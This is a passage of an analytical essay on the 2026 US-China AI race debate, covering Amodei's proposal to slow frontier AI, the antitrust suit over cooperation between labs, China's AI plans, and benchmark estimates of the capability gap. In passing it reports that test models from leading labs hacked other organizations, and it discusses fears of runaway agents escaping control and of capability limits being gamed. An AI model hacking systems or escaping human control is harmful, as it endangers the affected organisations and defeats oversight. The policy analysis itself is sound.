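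Johnson has a good case against a moratorium that binds only Americans. Chinese companies were releasing models close to the American frontier in 2026, and they would probably keep working through an American pause. But Amodei had not proposed a moratorium, and his condition that slowing must stop once the lead is gone accepts Johnson's main premise. Amodei's disagreement with Johnson and Trump is about how dangerous the technology is. Someone who thinks a swarm of agents could seize the internet within a year will give up part of the lead to prevent it, while someone who thinks the warnings are exaggerated will see the delay as mainly helping China. The race argument cannot settle who is right about the danger, and Trump dismissed the warnings without offering evidence.

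People also had a financial reason to continue AI development. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations of AI growth, and that a record third of American wealth was in those stocks. A slowdown that frightened investors could hurt retirement savings long before anyone knew whether it had made AI safer. Politicians seldom cited this concern and talked about China instead.

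David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, instead told the laboratories in posts on X to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He also doubted that their motive was altruistic, saying companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

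In NPR's account of the exchange, Sacks raises no objection about China. That fits his view that winning means having the world run on American technology, because a laboratory that delays one model does not lose a global market. He was right that each company could slow down alone, but the danger the laboratories described also depends on what less careful companies do. If Anthropic waited three months and its competitors did not, the competitors' models would determine the level of risk, and Anthropic would have less money and influence to change their behavior.

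### Objections to the China premise

Other critics wanted AI to slow down but thought that the passage on China undermined the plan. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. It was beating OpenAI, preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that applies to everyone hurts the leading company less than those trying to catch up, because it preserves the leader's position. Amodei's promise that the plan would not sacrifice "commercial advantage" gives some support to the suspicion that the plan serves Anthropic's interests. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and Karpf allowed that Amodei's concern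 might be genuine, but he objected to letting the industry police itself.

Alex Shultz, a technology journalist, welcomed the embedded evaluators but objected to nearly everything Amodei said about China. Shultz argued that Amodei implied, without evidence, that people in China do not worry about losing control of AI. Amodei also described American companies as "carefully preventing" these risks, the same week that OpenAI admitted to six more examples of worrying behavior by its models. In Shultz's view, the United States has to work with China on catastrophic risk more than with any other country, and the founder of a technology company should not make recommendations that inflame relations between the two countries.

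The point about American carefulness is the more damaging one, because Amodei's argument depends on a difference between the two countries' laboratories. The essay describes a serious American failure and calls for every American company to act as if the failure had been its own. If American laboratories cannot reliably control their models, a Chinese lead would replace one careless group with another. The remaining reason to prefer an American lead would be political, based on what each government would do with an AI it could control. Amodei and many other Americans have such a reason, but it is separate from the argument about safety.

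Bauschard (2026) addressed that political reason in *The Race to What?*. Bauschard, who writes about AI in education and knows competitive debate, agreed with Amodei that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but called the rest of Amodei's argument "an incomplete link chain". Bauschard argued that a country can lead in model tests, hacking, robotics, factories or adoption, and that different countries may lead in different areas. A better test score does not by itself produce military dominance, because someone still has to build drones, power the factories and train the soldiers. For Bauschard, the race matters because of specific gaps, such as Chinese software that could disable American weapons faster than Americans could repair them. Bauschard wanted Amodei to say which gap would be decisive, how large it would have to be and how long it would last.

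Bauschard also saw a contradiction in the essay, where AI may escape human control when Amodei writes about safety but obediently serves the government that owns it when he writes about China. The two descriptions can be consistent, since Amodei treats them as alternatives in which Chinese projects either lose control of AI or keep it and dominate. But the alternatives call for different policies. If AI is likely to escape control, China's leaders have as much to fear as Americans do, and an agreement is more useful than a long American lead. If AI is likely to stay obedient, the lead is very valuable and the case for slowing is weaker. Amodei wants to guard against both outcomes, which is reasonable under uncertainty, but he does not explain in the essay how to choose when the policies conflict.

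Bauschard's most worrying point is about how China would see a long American lead. A March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. A lead that Americans see as a safety margin might look to China like "a closing window". Nobody knows how likely this is. It depends on whether Chinese leaders also believe AGI would be decisive, a belief American speakers have done a good deal to spread.

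Other writers had raised similar complaints about Amodei's earlier work. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, lists assumptions it says Anthropic takes for granted. One is that if Chinese models come close to American ones, China will win at using them in its economy and army. ChinAI also compares the company's approach to that of Christians who justify war because they believe the end times are near. The comparison is harsh, since events can test Amodei's forecasts, but a short deadline does make extreme measures easier to defend. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews the dangers Amodei foresees, including mass manipulation by governments and corporations, drone swarms and a global dictatorship. An American lead would not remove all of these dangers, since corporations can manipulate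 people whichever country is ahead.

### Antitrust law and agreements between laboratories

Amodei's second step has a legal problem that the first does not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may improve its products as slowly as it likes, but if competitors agree to slow down, customers lose the better products that competition would have given them.

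In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large carmakers under antitrust law for conspiring to hold back devices that reduce smog, and the carmakers settled by promising to stop. Good intentions do not necessarily protect an agreement among competitors. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices left it to Congress to decide whether competition was bad for the public in a particular industry.

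Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold certain safety conversations. Governments would not have to take part in the conversations. Two days after the essay, Altman announced that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law. The following day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

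On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an order stopping the agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the plaintiffs built their case from public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or secret witnesses, and alleged that the companies had "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

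The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Executives who publicly share an opinion have not necessarily agreed to anything, and on September 12 Altman committed OpenAI only to admitting evaluators, which would not make its products worse for customers. The weeks of private work that Lehane confirmed are a greater legal risk, depending on what the companies discussed. Even if the suit fails, it may discourage coordination because careful lawyers will advise the laboratories to say less to each other.

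Opponents of the waiver came from both the left and the right. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed another way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership. Hanley has worked for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative site The Patriot Post, carried the demand that the companies "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Some of the technology giants that had warned in 2021 that antitrust law would slow American innovation and help China were now asking for relief from it so that they could slow down together.

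In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill for a narrower exemption, which would protect AI laboratories that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The bill would not have covered the main part of Amodei's second step, an agreement on how fast to train models, which is much harder to defend than sharing news of an attack. An American waiver would also not protect the companies in Europe. Constantin reported that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and has since written only one soft protection for standards that competitors agree on, which covers sustainability.

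A simpler legal route is for Congress or a regulator to order every laboratory to wait. Companies that obeyed would be following the law and would not need to agree with each other on anything. The *Buist* plaintiffs point out that no agency had compelled the conduct they complain about. To get such an order, the companies would have to persuade the same government that had just told them slowing down would lose the race.

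### Refusing to race

Some politicians and researchers reject the idea that anyone could win the race. Coxon and Gao think the danger comes from racing itself, and that a system that escapes control would be a catastrophe for both countries. On this view, nobody should reach the goal of the race, at least not soon.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, took this concern to Congress before the September debate. In a letter of August 10 (Rep. Casar's office, 2026), he asked Johnson to immediately schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. He cited the announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their test models had hacked other organizations, and called advanced models "a clear risk to the safety and security of the American people." Casar was using the language of national security to describe a threat from American software.

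In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), objected that the bill would cover systems people already use. A ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late, but the lower the threshold is set, the more ordinary products the ban covers.

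China is the harder problem for the bill's supporters. An American ban would apply to American companies and foreign ones doing business in the country, but not to a Chinese company training a model for the Chinese government. The ban would still help if superintelligence is uncontrollable, because it would stop some of the laboratories most likely to build it first, leaving more time to negotiate a treaty. But if a government could control superintelligence, the ban would leave that power to whoever kept working on it. Supporters therefore need an agreement with Beijing eventually. Sanders had already begun calling for cooperation with China in the spring.

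The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This was closer to Amodei's position by then, though Amodei wanted to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement rather than ban it. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

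### The hotline and the Accord

Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit in late September, less than two weeks after dismissing the warnings about AI. The White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei, who had asked for talks with China alongside export controls, praised the steps in a footnote to a later essay.

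The hotline is the only arrangement from 2026 in which both the American and Chinese governments take part. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages traveled between them. A line for AI incidents might let one government warn the other that a runaway system was attacking networks and that nobody had ordered the attack. This would reduce the risk that an accident starts a war. But a hotline does not slow AI development, and neither government can force the other to use it. To give such a warning, a government would have to admit a failure by one of its own country's laboratories.

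On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. In December, the government set deadlines for the work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

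This is close to what Johnson had wanted, with companies taking the lead on safety and Congress standing aside. The Accord also shows that an administration committed to winning the race would accept some safety measures, provided they did not limit how fast companies build. Its commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks one mainly faces embarrassment and the government's displeasure, which can matter a great deal if it sells to the government. The outside auditors may be useful, but a company can replace an auditor it hires, and an auditor who checks internal controls may never ask whether the company should delay its next model.

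### The proposals of November 30

OpenAI moved toward limits on capability itself in late November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that the whole industry adopt limits measured by perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and better models have lower scores. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next word or piece of a word as if it had to choose among eight equally likely options.

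A week later, on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that keeping people in control justified both building more AI and limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), laboratories would agree on limits that change over time and would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

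They described looking at AI through three "overlapping lenses", commercial, national and human, and wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 had tied every request to China, so treating national competition as one of three considerations was a large change of emphasis. Brockman was also a leading donor to the campaign against state AI laws, and companies can agree to restrain themselves without state legislation.

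The proposal depends on the laboratories to keep to the limits, at least at first. That brings back the antitrust problem, since the *Buist* plaintiffs accuse competing laboratories of agreeing on how good their products may become. The use of perplexity as the measure is also disputed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), published on December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push laboratories toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward after it has learned to predict text. A laboratory could then keep its score within the limit while its agents became far better at hacking.

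On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which called for a law requiring companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, and slow frontier development in general. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", giving as the first reason that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

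The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026) reported in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is too short for any rival, Chinese or American, to gain much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests investors did not think it costly, though share prices move for many reasons.

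The legal version would use up more of the American lead. If each new generation of models had to wait 90 days before helping to build its successor, the waits for two generations would total about six months, which is roughly the length of the lead by some estimates. The actual delay would be shorter because engineers and older models could keep working during the wait. But a government that accepted Amodei's rule about staying within the lead might be able to require the wait for only a generation or two, unless China adopted one as well.

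Courts and regulators could enforce a federal law, unlike the Accord or OpenAI's proposal, and obeying it would not expose the companies to antitrust suits. It would need votes in the new Democratic Congress and the signature of a president who had called the warnings exaggerated. It would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Amodei still proposes to address that by withholding chips while talking to the Chinese government. The Senate had three chip bills pending before it had any bill on pacing.

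## What China is aiming at and how close it is

In each of these disputes, Americans argued about how to beat China and said much less about what China is trying to do. The race argument usually claims that the two countries compete in AI, that both are trying to reach AGI first, and that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. Each claim could be true without the others. Chinese and American companies could compete for customers even if Beijing cared little about AGI, and a country could reach AGI first and lose its lead within months.

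### Why being first might be decisive

In his June 2024 essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a short lead in AI could be decisive. He expected AGI by about 2027, after which companies would run millions of copies of it as AI researchers. These could make perhaps a decade of progress in a year and produce superintelligence. A country with superintelligence would improve its weapons and factories so quickly that a rival a year or two behind might be as outmatched as Iraq's army was in the 1991 Gulf War.

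Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to this argument, because a country that can destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate even if its computers are poor. Rendall and colleagues review ways superintelligence might remove that protection, such as finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or building an impenetrable missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them.

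Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to have a healthy lead for safety reasons. He argued that it could "cash in" part of that lead to do extra work on controlling the technology, which is close to what Amodei proposed two years later. Washington could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack before America built superintelligence or refuse its terms afterwards. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

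In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI and urged Congress to fund the leading AI, cloud and data center companies through long-term contracts. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent because American leaders started it partly out of fear of a German atomic bomb, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one.

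### What Chinese officials have planned

China's main plan for AI is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It sets adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices, which are meant to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer pointed out. Its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with demographic change, and it follows the pattern of Internet+, a 2015 plan to spread the internet through Chinese industry. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which countries adopted over decades without any of them winning a race.

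In China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, officials promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but they don't commit to a method or date. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", a tool with many uses, so it may not refer to what Americans mean by AGI. Still, the interest is real and goes back to at least April 2023, when the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to general AI.

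Beijing's actions are better evidence of its aims than its public plans, which can leave out the most sensitive ones. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state program to build AGI would need. Such a program would have to take scarce chips from companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, which would be hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies still publish many of their models for anyone to download, although Anthropic reports that they have begun to keep their best ones private.

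The strongest official evidence that China is aiming for AGI is its 2017 plan, which sets a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. But that goal covers research, technology and applications together, so China could meet it without building AGI.

China's army is also interested in AI, though this doesn't necessarily mean it expects AGI. Anthropic says Chinese military planners hope AI will help them overtake American forces, and reports that the army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This weakens a claim in The Cairo Review that China's leading AI developers have little or no connection to the military. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2026 that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had kept the army from deploying them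 widely, according to a Chinese summary in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, an essay by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that circulated in 2025, disputes the story that China is racing America to superintelligence in order to gain lasting dominance over the world. He concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Someone who rejects it can still believe that China wants better AI than America's. The story could also be true even if Americans are the ones spreading it, so the Chinese plans are better evidence for his conclusion than the identity of the people telling the story.

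If winning the AI race means getting AI into use everywhere, as David Sacks defined it, China's AI+ Initiative is plainly a rival program. There is little sign that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first, which was the main fear behind Biden's chip policy after ChatGPT.

### What Chinese companies want

Some Chinese executives talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Transformer reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) that Alibaba had already pledged for AI and cloud computing over three years. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu, like many American executives, has a commercial reason to predict high demand for it.

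Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. China is investing in robots as well as data centers, which is consistent with their view.

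Chinese companies also spend far less. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. That comparison overstates the gap, since Alibaba's pledge is several times larger than Microsoft's investment. Computing power is a fairer measure. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to an estimate reported in Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). That is five times what ByteDance's main AI team has and more than 36 times what DeepSeek has.

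Low spending shows that Chinese companies are not racing as fast as American ones, but it is weaker evidence of what they want, because Washington has blocked them from buying the best chips for four years. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for companies that have so little of it. If the export controls ended, some of these companies might make that bet.

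### Why estimates of the gap differ

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). This is the most careful public estimate of how far China is from the frontier.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treated each model as a student and each test task as an exam question, then estimated how able each model was and how hard each task was from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the formula it used, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

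p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so the chance is one half when ability and difficulty are equal, and rises as ability pulls ahead. CAISI converted the results to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

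DeepSeek's own figures made the same model look only two months behind, mainly because the company chose different tests. On published mathematics and science questions, V4 was close to the best American model, scoring 97% against 100% on one mathematics contest. It did much worse on a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, scoring 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, the scores were 32% and 71%. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are usually a better guide to how a model will handle new work. CAISI also committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It chose to give hacking the same weight as mathematics, however, and a different weighting would change its estimate of the gap.

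Within two weeks of the estimate, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during Trump's May summit in China that the two countries could agree on an AI safety protocol only because America was ahead, and Axios cited the eight-month figure as a sign that the lead might be slim.

The gap also varies by skill, so people looking at the same model could reach opposite conclusions about the race. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work, which asked models to produce things like spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026). That same week, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' testing offices, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software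 flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret than months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' best models, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-run newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Percentage gaps shrink when a test becomes too easy, because the leader cannot score above 100% and everyone else catches up.

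Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by combining many tests, made its index harder on October 27 by giving more weight to private questions and to long tasks that models must carry out on their own. On the new index, the best Chinese model was 12 points behind the best American one, compared with 4 points on the old index in January. The change in the index probably explains much of that increase. But by December 8, after a burst of American releases, the gap on the new index had grown to 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, at 47. Huxiu reported that no Chinese model was in the top ten. Since October 27, the best American score had risen by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

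A gap can grow in points while staying the same in months, because the gap in months is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. At the pace of those six weeks, 18 points is less than four months of American progress. That pace may not last, but it explains how Britain's AI Security Institute could report on the same day that the gap in hacking had "broadly held". *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026) found that a Chinese model released in October matched an American one from June on three simulated networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

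An estimate made just after a big Chinese release, as in July, will also look better for China than one made after a month of American releases. These comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can test, and companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Epoch's figure leaves out any Chinese model whose maker keeps the weights private.

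Price matters to anyone who thinks the race is about use, and it has moved in America's favor. In April, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs. By December, Huxiu found, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher. One comparison is not enough to show what customers will pay overall, but it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are cheaper.

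### Whether a lead would last

For most of the period measured, the United States has kept a sizable lead over China in AI without widening it. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, August 2024) put China about a year behind. If every lead compounded, the United States should have pulled steadily away over those three years, but it did not. Chinese laboratories kept up partly through distillation and smuggled chips, but they also learned from published research and hired very good engineers.

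Anthropic answers that the next few years will be different because AI is starting to do the research. Some evidence supports this. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's model development tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. Huxiu reported that the daily work of OpenAI's AI agents rose from half a working day per researcher in May to 5.7 working days in October. But each active OpenAI researcher ran only 1.68 times as many experiments as in 2025, so research sped up far less than the agents' work grew, perhaps because experiments also need chips and people to judge the results.

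The wider gap in December could be an early sign that the lead is compounding, or it could reflect a burst of releases that Chinese companies will match by spring, as they have after earlier bursts. Measurements on the same tests over the next year should help show which is right.

Even a lasting lead in AI models would not guarantee a decisive advantage over China. For Aschenbrenner's plan to work, the lead would have to survive espionage, last through the slow process of building new weapons, and then be enough to force terms on a country with nuclear weapons.

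A short lead still has some value. The UK institute tracks the hacking gap to estimate how soon anyone will be able to download hacking abilities that only the leading companies have now. In July it put this at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. That helps software companies that are fixing flaws, but it leaves very little time to negotiate a safety agreement with Beijing.

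## How one frame supports opposite policies

American speakers have used the race with China to argue for conflicting policies. At a September 2025 conference, Dario Amodei, AMD's Lisa Su and Senator Ted Cruz did not question the race itself. Amodei and Su disagreed over technology exports, and Axios reported that Cruz wanted beating China to come before regulation.

### The six disputes side by side

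The table gives the strongest race argument on each side of each dispute, and the factual claim that side needs to get from that argument to its policy. It leaves out the racers because they are always America and China. Many defenders of state laws and of copyright never argued about China, and their rows cover only those who did.

| Dispute and side | Goal of the race | Feared loss | Policy | Factual claim that carries the conclusion |
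|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust: against breakups | Lead in innovation | Chinese giants replace weakened American ones | Leave large companies whole | Very large companies do the research that matters |
| Antitrust: for breakups | Lead in innovation | Protected monopolies stagnate | Break up or restrain dominant companies | Breakthroughs come from newcomers that monopolists would crush |
| Open-weight models: publish | Models that the world builds on | Startups and foreign users adopt Chinese models | Release weights and allow open models | Wide use is worth more than a short technical lead |
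| Open-weight models: restrict | Control over the best AI and its supply | American weights arm China, or Chinese weights create dependence | Limit what Americans publish or use | Open weights help China more than they help America |
| Chips: sell | A world that runs on American technology | Developers move to Huawei | License sales to China | Controls strengthen Huawei more than they slow Chinese AI |
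| Chips: withhold | The most computing power and the best models | China catches up and uses AI for war and repression | Ban sales and close loopholes | Huawei cannot fill the gap in time |
| State laws: block | Fastest development | Compliance costs give China the lead | Federal preemption | Differing state rules slow companies enough to matter |
| State laws: defend | Secure models that the public trusts | Theft, or a disaster that turns people against AI | Keep rules for the largest developers | The rules prevent theft or accidents at a small cost |
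| Copyright: free training | Models trained on the most data | Chinese developers use works that Americans cannot | Treat training as fair use | Companies cannot license enough works |
| Copyright: paid training | Good AI and cultural influence | Writers and studios lose the income that pays for new work | Require permission and payment | AI will keep needing new professional work |
| Pacing: against | Reach advanced AI first | China overtakes during a pause | No moratorium | China would keep going, and the warnings are exaggerated |
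| Pacing: for | Stay ahead and keep AI under control | Runaway AI, or a Chinese lead | Slow down within the lead and withhold chips | The lead is long enough to use for safety work |

The antitrust rows are the clearest case. Both sides want the same lead in innovation and fear losing it to the same country, so only the last column can explain why one would protect Google and the other would break it up. In most of the other disputes, the two sides also have different goals. Choosing a goal is partly a judgment about what is worth winning, which facts can't settle. But speakers seldom defend their choice, and someone who accepts the other side's goal can usually still support their original policy by changing their factual claim.

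People who fought data centers over their power bills have no row because they made no race argument.

### Nvidia and Anthropic on chips

The chip dispute can be written out so that the two arguments share everything except one step:

1. The United States and China are in a race over AI.
2. Washington should choose the chip policy that leaves America further ahead.
3. Nvidia: selling chips to China leaves America further ahead. Anthropic: selling them leaves America less far ahead.
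4. Nvidia: so allow the sales. Anthropic: so ban them.

Both arguments share the first two steps, so those steps cannot favor either policy. If Nvidia and Anthropic swapped their beliefs at step 3 and kept everything else, they would also swap policies. Someone who rejects the idea of a race and only wants China's military to have less AI would still have to answer the question in step 3.

Nvidia measures who is ahead by users, while Anthropic measures it by computing power and ability, but they would disagree about chip controls under either measure. Anthropic can argue that American chips would help Chinese companies win users abroad, and Nvidia can argue that controls would help China build its own chip industry. Both arguments depend on how fast Huawei can replace the chips that China is not allowed to buy.

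Each company's position depends on whether the chip sales that the controls prevent exceed the extra chips that Huawei makes because of them. If they do, the controls leave China with less computing power. David Feith gave the Senate an estimate that Huawei's total output in 2026 would be no more than the equivalent of 160,000 Nvidia B300s. Suppose, for illustration, that freer sales would send China the equivalent of 500,000 B300s in a year, about 7% of the American total. Even if Huawei made all its chips that year only because of the controls, China would still have the equivalent of at least 340,000 fewer B300s. The controls would backfire within the year only if Huawei made more than three times Feith's maximum.

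Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger over a year or two, though smuggling reduces the benefit of the controls. Nobody knows which side is right over ten years. In a debate at Johns Hopkins University reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that bans on advanced chips were the problem and money never had been. That is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese laboratories now, but it doesn't show what Huawei will be able to make in 2035. Phenomenal World's judgment that the controls may have spurred Chinese innovation is an estimate not based on measurement. Both sides could be right if the controls hurt DeepSeek today and help Huawei later. The choice of policy would then depend on which period matters more, and the claim that America must win doesn't settle that because it includes no end date for the race.

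### Why opponents share the frame

Few speakers who disagree with a race argument deny that there is a race, partly because it is so easy to use the argument for a different policy. A company or advocate only has to agree that China is a rival and add a claim about what would help America. The political scientists Béland and Cox use the term "coalition magnets" for ideas that are ambiguous enough to attract groups with different interests, and that skilled advocates use to bring those groups together. Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. "Winning the AI race" is ambiguous in the same way, but while Béland and Cox describe how such ideas open a path to reform, the groups that have adopted the race argument still fight each other over policy.

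The frame also appeals to officials of both parties. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes "AI nationalism" as the belief, shared by senators and company witnesses, that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, and start saying that "we need to beat the Chinese", according to Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favors a restrained foreign policy. Andreessen may be overstating his own persuasiveness, but lobbyists also seem to believe the argument is effective. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, told the same magazine that very experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works".

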